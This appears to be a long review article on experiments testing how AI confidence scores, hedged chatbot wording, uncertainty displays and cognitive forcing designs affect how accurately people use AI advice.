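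Yet showing the score did not make final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to workers and the AI finding the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, the two seldom disagreed, so relying on it more changed few answers. When the AI was unsure, the workers' own answers were no better.

The workers' unaided predictions support the second part of this explanation. They were right 65% of the time overall and less accurate than the AI's in all five confidence bands, including the lowest. Under the ideal rule for using a confidence score, workers with only the score to go on should therefore have sided with the AI in every disagreement. Those who kept their own answers because the score was low reduced their accuracy slightly, on average.

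Simple arithmetic also makes the first part plausible. Suppose a worker disagreed with the AI on 4 of the 16 cases where its confidence was above 80%, and the AI was right in 80% of those disagreements. If seeing the score made her switch to the AI's answer 20 percentage points more often in those disagreements, she would get about half an answer more right over 40 cases, raising her accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Chance alone makes one person's accuracy over 40 cases vary by about 7 points, so a comparison of 36 people who saw the score with 36 who didn't could easily miss a gain this small. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one.

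To give workers an advantage, some groups were paired with an AI that lacked data on marital status, but final accuracy didn't rise in those groups either. The AI was right on 83% of ordinary test cases without that attribute and 84% with it, so the advantage was small and is unlikely to have made workers better than the AI on the cases where it was uncertain. This left open whether confidence scores help people who know things the AI doesn't.

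Zhang and colleagues also replaced the score with a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. The nine people who saw the chart relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level, as did people who saw neither the chart nor the score.

A rise in accuracy would not have shown that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, either. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on detecting deception in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Telling people how accurate the AI was and explaining its predictions made them accept more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong, and that alone made them more accurate.

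### When the score is wrong

Many AI systems are less well calibrated than the one in the income experiment, and neural networks and language models tend to be overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a system's confidence scores are too high or too low, and whether warning people helps.

In one experiment, 252 people judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a colour bar, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

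In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. In the second, the software stated before practice whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. It also told participants after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. Each of the six groups had 42 people.

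| AI's average confidence | Noticed the error, without support | Noticed the error, with support | Gain in accuracy from advice, without support | Gain in accuracy from advice, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | no error | no error | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

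Without support, most participants thought the inaccurate scores were about right, and they trusted the AI as much as participants with accurate scores did. But an error of ten percentage points in the average score cut the benefit of advice by roughly 40%. Overconfident scores led people to switch to wrong answers more often (41%, up from 28%). Underconfident scores led them to follow the AI less, including when it was right.

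With support, about three-quarters of participants noticed the error, but their decisions did not improve significantly. Participants with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers less often (32%), but they also followed its correct advice less often, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Participants were right to doubt the confidence scores, but they also came to trust the predictions less. Trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although they were just as accurate as before. For the underconfident AI, it fell from 5.0 to 4.4.

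Li and colleagues' wording of the warnings may have contributed. To correct a score, a user needs to know how far off it is as well as in which direction. The overconfidence warning gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The underconfidence warning exaggerated the gap by the same amount. The comparison between supported and unsupported groups is also weaker than the comparisons within each experiment, because the researchers ran the two experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people between them.

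The groups shown scores that were accurate on average did well. If they started near the 65% that people averaged on these photographs without help, advice raised their accuracy to about 77%, above the AI's own 70%, which would be complementary performance. The scores alone are unlikely to explain this, since Li and colleagues matched confidence to accuracy only on average, and a system that attached 70% to every answer would have met the same standard. People may also have had more to contribute than in the income task, because they had three cities to choose from and the AI was only slightly better than they were.

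Longer practice with feedback seems to work better than a warning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds to learn what an AI's confidence scores meant. In each round, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's choice of the more numerous colour and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so participants could succeed only by learning how the scores related to the outcomes. The AI was right half the time.

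| Type of score | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident scores judged the AI as well as people with standard ones. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the confidence on the screen and *v* is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then

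log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its score. After each answer, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Someone who learns that an AI is overconfident lowers *b*, and so reads every score as lower than she did before. Before any feedback, the estimated averages were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. A person with these values reads a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 10% as about 29%, so she takes low scores less seriously than she should.

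Reversed scores require a negative *w*, which many people never reached. In the group shown reversed scores, 44% failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed stopped trusting high scores, and their *w* ended near zero on average, which means that they had stopped using the score.

The dots task made it unusually easy to learn from the AI's confidence scores. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have correctly classified 97% of the answers as right or wrong. Participants also had no useful judgment of their own to weigh against the score. Users of real software have to learn from noisier scores while forming their own view of each case, and they often never find out whether they or the AI was right.

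### Whether to show the true probability

If people misread accurate confidence scores, designers might get better decisions by displaying inaccurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using four kinds of two-choice question: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. Participants answered by marking a slider, moving closer to one end the more confident they were. They then saw the advice on the same slider and could move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time.

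The researchers first recorded how people responded to this advice. They adjusted their answers only about half the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict whether a person would move her mark and how far, and used it to search for the display that would lead to the most accurate final answers. The search covered displays of the form

displayed confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−(*α*|*A*| + *β*))),

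where |*A*| is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in its answer. Setting *α* to 1 and *β* to 0 leaves the score alone. With both set to 1, a score of 60% becomes 80%, a score of 90% becomes 96%, and nothing appears below 73%. The AI's recommended answer never changes. In the best display the search found, *β* was large, so even weak leanings appeared as fairly confident advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and showed each one either the original or the exaggerated scores. The exaggerated scores raised accuracy in nearly all tasks. With British participants, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The overall gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data. Gains were larger in the two tasks where the advice was right about 90% of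 the time than in the two where it was right 78%.

That difference may explain why exaggeration worked. The people whose behaviour the researchers had modelled were right 64% to 73% of the time before they saw the advice, so the adviser was clearly better, and anything that made people follow it more was likely to help. When advice is 90% accurate, the break-even ratio of 9 strongly favours compliance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than people alone, scores that were too high made decisions worse. Exaggeration can get people to defer to a better adviser without helping them spot its mistakes.

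Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, altered scores for a different reason. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under risk, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*).

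Nizri and colleagues set *γ* to 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. At that value, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. A system would therefore have to display 90% to convey a true probability of 79%. The researchers calibrated a neural network's scores and then applied an approximate inverse of the formula to them.

In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating. They earned or lost money depending on whether the borrower repaid. Participants went through 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the system. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores, or either type of score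 with the correction from prospect theory. A fifth group saw corrected scores paired with random outcomes.

Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's actions tracked the scores. In both experiments, actions correlated most strongly with calibrated scores that also had the correction. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with corrected raw scores in the loan task. Trust ratings did not differ detectably among the four versions with real outcomes.

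A higher correlation doesn't show that people made better decisions, and Nizri and colleagues did not report whether participants cancelled the right outings or approved the right loans. The correction also pushes scores towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation by itself. The researchers point out that the correlation was lower in the group with random outcomes, which saw similar scores. This doesn't rule out the effect of a wider spread, because people in that group had learned from 20 outcomes that the scores were worthless and so had good reason to ignore them.

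An obvious objection to both proposals is that they misinform users. Li and colleagues warn that whoever controls the display could steer people into harmful choices, especially where the stakes are high or someone has an interest in the outcome. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead the user and state that the method is not suitable for practical use. They still defend the principle, arguing that people are bad at intuitive probability, so someone who reads 70% may not absorb what it means, and a changed figure could nudge her to use the advice better. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou said that uncalibrated, confident-seeming AI "ends up being more beneficial for the human user". Nizri and colleagues offer a stronger defense. If a person interprets a displayed 90% as 79%, then displaying 90% when the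 true figure is 79% gives her a more accurate belief than displaying 79% would.

Exaggerating a confidence score can correct for how people misread it, but only while they keep misreading it in the way the designer expects. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 rounds of feedback. Users who learned to discount an exaggerated score would undo the correction, and some might also lose trust in the answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people would not change during the study.

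People also use probabilities for decisions that don't depend only on which outcome is more likely. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple who might move their wedding indoors because of a 30% chance of rain. A display that lowered this figure to push them towards the more likely outcome, a dry day, would hide the risk they care about. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest choosing *α* and *β* to reflect how serious mistakes are, but one setting can't suit everyone if the same mistake would have different consequences for different users.

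Designers can adapt a score to its users without making it false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also start from evidence that people struggle to tell from confidence values when to trust a prediction, but their multicalibrated scores are still true frequencies. The objection that adjusted scores misinform people therefore doesn't apply, although the gain in their card game was small.

### Prediction sets

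A system can also express uncertainty by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate, such as 90% of the time. The system might list one animal for an easy photograph and five for a blurred one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested lists of possible answers that grow longer when the model is less certain. In the study, 600 paid participants gave 42,500 answers in classification tasks. People were more accurate with these lists than without help, and more accurate than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. This suggests that people benefited from the variation in length. The lists did not consistently make decisions faster, perhaps because reading several options takes effort. Where the model performed especially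 badly on some group, its lists could make people less accurate on that group.

These comparisons don't establish whether a list is better than a percentage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains why a list's effect is hard to predict even in theory. A rational person can use a calibrated probability to decide how much weight to give an answer, but a list doesn't rank its members. Two listed diagnoses might be equally likely, or one might be almost certain while the other barely made the list. A doctor who can't tell which is the case has to rely on her own judgment or on past experience with similar lists.

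## Experiments on uncertainty shown in chatbot answers

In experiments on numerical scores, a predictive model chooses among a few possible answers, so one number covers each piece of advice. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes prose. Its answer to a question about food poisoning might name a germ, explain how the illness spreads and recommend a treatment, and be right about the germ but wrong about the treatment. The prose also acts as an unplanned confidence display, because readers tend to take fluent, detailed writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. But a language model writes fluently even when it is wrong.

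### Where a model's confidence comes from

Developers can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it computes while writing, from how often its answers to the same question agree, or from what it writes about its own certainty.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a short answer in free text, she can ask the model whether the answer is true and look up the probability of the token "true". Probabilities inside ordinary sentences are harder to interpret. A model might give "doctor" a probability of only 50% simply because "physician" would do equally well. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, point out that users probably want to know how likely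 the answer is to be correct, which the probability of its wording may not reflect.

Developers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers match. The 2022 paper *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* gave an early demonstration. The researchers drew 41 answers to each question in a set of medical exam questions and withheld the model's answer when too few of them agreed. When they withheld 45% of the answers, the model got 82.5% of the remaining questions right. The method multiplies the computation needed, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

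The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. Words are a problem because models don't use them as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimated the probabilities behind the phrases that models use. When GPT-4o answered science questions, "almost certain" corresponded to a mean probability of 68%, slightly below "I think" at 71%. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, "quite sure" corresponded to 56% and "but I think" to 96%. A reader who took these phrases in their ordinary sense would put more trust in the answers with lower probabilities.

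Training can bring a model's uncertainty phrases closer to ordinary usage. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) converted calibrated confidence scores into phrases, using a survey in which people had matched phrases to probability ranges. A model trained on answers containing these phrases then produced well-calibrated phrases of its own.

How much people rely on an answer also depends on the phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The order in between was less predictable. People relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 68% for both "I'm fairly sure it's" and the neutral "I would answer it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which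 suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of the middle phrases could be noise, but the gap between the extremes is too large to be noise.

### What models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from the text alone whether a chatbot's answer is right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which earlier research had found more accurate than the confidence that models state. The 301 participants did not see these figures. They read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that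 the answer was right.

In the experiments with ordinary explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of all three models and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence, based on token probabilities, was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore gave readers very little of the information in the token probabilities about which answers to doubt.

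Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People would have less room to overestimate a more accurate chatbot, but they wouldn't necessarily find it easier to judge, because its remaining mistakes may look just as convincing.

In further experiments, the researchers varied whether the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident when the model expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure above, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

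Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their probabilities warrant. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of different answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

To test whether matching the wording to the model's confidence would help, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two already matched, such as "not sure" where the model's probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation using existing ratings, and no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

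Better judgment of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made no difference to their accuracy. People could tell when an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it.

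### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues studied people who could look up an answer if they doubted it. The 404 participants answered yes/no medical questions that the researchers didn't expect them to be able to answer alone. Some worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. Depending on the group, these answers expressed no uncertainty, included a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or included an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

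Participants who saw the first-person phrases were less confident in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than participants who saw no hedging. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from less overreliance, although some overreliance remained. The impersonal phrases had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person phrases work better than impersonal ones, because the difference between their effects may not be statistically significant.

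Kim and colleagues attached the uncertainty phrases at random to right and wrong answers, so the phrases gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation for the gain is that doubt made people consult other sources or think harder, and that this helped more on wrong answers than it hurt on right ones.

Random hedging could lower people's accuracy when the AI is more accurate. If it led people to correct 20 more of every 100 wrong answers but to reject 5 more of every 100 right ones, its break-even ratio would be 4, so it would lower their accuracy with any AI that was right more than 80% of the time. To avoid this, an accurate chatbot would have to hedge mainly on the answers it was likely to get wrong, which requires one of the confidence estimates described above.

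### Marking words, reasoning steps or whole answers

Since one chatbot answer can contain both reliable and unreliable claims, a designer might mark the uncertainty of each part separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 university graduates without medical jobs. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could click links in the AI's answer or use a search panel before giving their own.

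Everyone saw the same text, but each group of 48 saw a different display:

- The baseline group saw no uncertainty information.
- The token-level group saw uncertain words shaded in red, using the model's token probabilities.
- The relation-level group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's own estimate.
- The output-level group saw a single score for the whole answer, which the model had also stated itself.

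| Display | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Token-level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Relation-level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Output-level | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Token-level shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by nearly the same amount for right and wrong answers. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. People may have agreed more because red shading on a few words made the rest of the answer look safe. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, but opinions of it were more divided than opinions of the other two displays.

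The relation-level and output-level displays did not significantly change agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. That could be an improvement, since people in the baseline group rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 on average but got a third of their answers wrong. However, no display significantly changed accuracy, and the output-level group scored lowest.

The relation-level diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the baseline group. They also clicked on fewer links, but the size of that drop is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues report a fall from 55.7% to 31.8%, but their separate rates for the relation-level group, 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, can't average 31.8%.

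Less checking isn't always bad. People shown the diagram searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second rate was about the same as the baseline group's overall rate, so most of the searches people skipped were on questions the AI got right. The diagram may have helped them decide when to search, but they didn't find enough errors to raise their accuracy. The questions were hard even with a search engine. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of them right.

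The uncertainty estimates may also have been too poor to help. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of these estimates, because they wanted to reproduce how current models behave, including overconfidence on wrong answers. The experiment shows how three plausible designs performed, but it can't isolate the effect of how finely they divided the answer, because the displays also differed in where the estimates came from and how they looked.

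### Confidence that spreads to the user

A chatbot's answer can also change how people judge their own work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Participants could use a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step.

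In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, and they chose to see it for 81% of events. More than half of the plans they submitted after seeing it were over 80% similar to the AI's text. Plans written with the advice looked better, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But only 15% of the plans written with the advice included the step missing from the AI's plan, against 30% of those written without it. The same screen had shown a standard warning that AI can make mistakes and a suggestion to check important information.

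People who asked for advice were already less confident planners, so they might have missed the step anyway. Few people in either group included it, and GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans. Still, the result suggests a kind of overreliance that marking uncertain words can't prevent, because the advice omitted the step and a display can only mark words that are in the answer.

In the second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. Because assignment was random, this effect can't be due to differences between people who want advice and people who don't.

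*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed higher after they stopped using a confident AI. In another experiment, people who solved law-school reasoning problems with a language model scored about 3 points above a standard baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Inflated self-confidence makes it harder to use an AI's confidence score well, because the user should ideally compare the AI's chance of being right with her own. If reading the AI's answer raises her estimate of both, she learns less from the comparison.

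### Experts choosing between two chatbots

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the questions, so they had few ways to correct a chatbot. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead observed 23 experienced trivia players. The players competed in tournaments in nine teams, working with 16 AI agents that contestants had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence percentage and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

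The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they could have reached by always picking the better of their two agents. This is complementary performance, though the question writers had aimed for it by designing questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone.

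Confidence scores contributed little to this success. One of the researchers, an experienced trivia player, watched recordings of the games and noted what the teams based their decisions on. Teams relied on agreement between AI answers in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence scores in only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those based on the teams' own knowledge. The 52.3% figure comes from few decisions, but the scores did little better in a direct test. When the team and the AI disagreed, using the model's confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance.

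One reason is that the agents came from different developers, so their confidence percentages weren't comparable. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A confidence score can be useful for comparing answers from one agent but still mislead someone choosing between two agents.

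Agreement was a stronger signal, and all the coded decisions that followed it were correct, but it could still mislead teams. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. Models that learned from similar data can share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. A trial with physicians also tested a confidence signal based on several models.

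Explanations helped when they pointed to something the team could check. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. In one game, one agent backed the team's answer with 95% confidence and another suggested a different answer with 80% confidence. The team preferred the second agent's explanation because it cited the question's text, and switched to the right answer. But teams also favored explanations that merely contained quotations or repeated the question's words, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer.

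Teams also learned from the agents' records. Before some questions, they could mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own, and an agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether they muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Gor and colleagues caution that they only observed these choices and did not randomly vary the scores or explanations, so agents that gave good evidence may also have been facing easier questions.

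### Displays that help people tell right from wrong

Wording matched to the model's token probabilities has the most direct evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but that evidence comes from a simulation, and the benefit was limited to people's estimates of accuracy. Explanations that cite checkable evidence and agreement between models both look more useful for actual decisions, but the tournament that supports them had expert players and no random assignment. The relation-level diagram may have directed people's searches towards wrong answers without making their decisions more accurate.

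Longer explanations and token-level shading made people trust or follow the AI more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. First-person hedges added at random made people follow it less, which improved their accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment but could reduce it with a more reliable chatbot. For a designer who has only the model's stated confidence, checking whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones matters more than choosing whether to show it as a number, a phrase or a colour.

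## Experiments on judging first, waiting and asking for advice

A confidence display doesn't help people who accept advice without looking at it. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to make such people think first. In the best-known experiment, these functions helped people catch more of an AI's errors but also seem to have led them to use fewer of its right answers, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Later experiments have also found trade-offs more often than clear gains.

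### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking cause most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments and that doctors can prevent many of these errors. Doctors would learn to watch their own reasoning and interrupt it at known weak points. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture might make a habit of looking for a second. These strategies depended on training because doctors had to remember to interrupt themselves. A 2013 review by Croskerry and two colleagues noted that many of the obstacles to changing how people think are themselves biases.

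In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built the interruption into the software instead. They distinguish teaching, which aims to improve later decisions, from forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision. In medicine, forcing functions include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. They cite clinical research in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did. They also argue that diagnostic errors very often come from bias and poor use of information rather than from missing knowledge, though Sánchez's review gives the two causes about equal weight.

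Buçinca and colleagues took three designs from earlier research: judging first, waiting, and asking for advice. The case for judging first came from Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made predictions with help from a risk-assessment algorithm. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people made better decisions when they saw the algorithm's recommendation after making their own decision. When predicting loan defaults, though, people with the algorithm's help still did worse than the algorithm alone.

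In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that a slower algorithm helped people judge how accurate it was. They suggest that speed, which software designers usually aim for and which makes sense for a word processor, may be the wrong goal when an algorithm helps someone decide whether to grant parole.

A delay can also change what people think of the software. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they take visible effort as a sign of a good human prediction but trust an algorithm less when it is slow. A delay could therefore reduce overreliance either by giving people time to form their own view, which should help them spot wrong advice in particular, or by lowering their opinion of the program,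 which would make them doubt its right advice as well.

The reason for making people ask for advice was that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts their first idea, and they may be more receptive to advice they have requested.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the three designs with 199 American workers on Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a replacement from a second list of about ten. The best replacement was low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour, according to a formula that combined the two. Flavour similarity depended on how many flavour molecules two foods shared, which few participants could have known.

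A simulated AI gave the advice, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It was right on 18 of the 24 scored questions, or 75%. On the other six, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

Each participant answered half of the questions with one design and half with another. The main designs were:

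- **No AI:** participants saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Simple displays:** the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with the ingredients it had recognised and, for each of four replacements, the estimated reduction in carbohydrate and similarity in flavour. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- **Forcing designs:** the suggestion and explanation were the same, but participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the advice.

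| | No AI | Simple displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the source and the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found the source and the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

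When the AI was wrong, only 8% of answers given with a simple display identified the right ingredient, compared with nearly half of those given without AI. Forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost. The share of answers naming a wrong ingredient other than the one the AI suggested was about the same with simple displays (27%) and forcing designs (26%), so people who stopped following the wrong suggestion mostly found the right answer.

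The AI's mistakes were unusually easy to check because participants could compare its list of recognised ingredients with the photograph and notice that, for example, the rice was missing. Even so, people using the forcing designs chose the AI's wrong ingredient almost half the time.

Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. Buçinca and colleagues report the main figures for all three combined. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, unaided participants were right 49% of the time, while people using the three designs ended up right only 27% of the time. If the people who judged first behaved like the combined group, many of them must have chosen the right ingredient and then abandoned it after seeing the wrong advice.

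### Where the gain went

Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would raise accuracy over all questions, and it did not. They did not report accuracy on the questions the AI got right, but the team-accuracy formula gives an estimate. For the simple displays,

0.56 = 0.75*c* + 0.25 × 0.08,

so *c*, the chance of a right answer when the AI is right, is about 72%. For the forcing designs,

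0.57 = 0.75*c* + 0.25 × 0.27,

which makes *c* about 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have corrected 19 more of every 100 wrong suggestions and spoiled about 5 of every 100 right ones. The ratio is 3.8, just above the break-even ratio of 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time. Over 100 questions, people would gain 4.75 right answers where the AI was wrong and lose 3.75 where it was right.

The same calculation for the full task, including the best replacement, gives a gain of 6 per 100 wrong suggestions and a loss of about 4.7 per 100 right ones. The ratio of gain to loss is only 1.3, and accuracy was two points lower with forcing. Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The estimates are also rough, because the published percentages are rounded averages that the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

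People with either kind of AI help were well below the 75% accuracy they could have reached on the carbohydrate source by always accepting the AI's suggestion. If they reacted the same way to other AIs, forcing would lower their accuracy by 2.6 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time and raise it by 4.6 points with one that was right only 60% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and using the AI's uncertainty to help identify those cases. They did not test this. It would require a confidence score that was lower when the AI was mistaken, and people might start to treat the interruption as a warning that the advice was wrong.

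### Ratings and the need for cognition

Participants rated each design from 1 to 5, and the results are milder than the common claim that people dislike forcing functions.

| Statement | No AI | Simple displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
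| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

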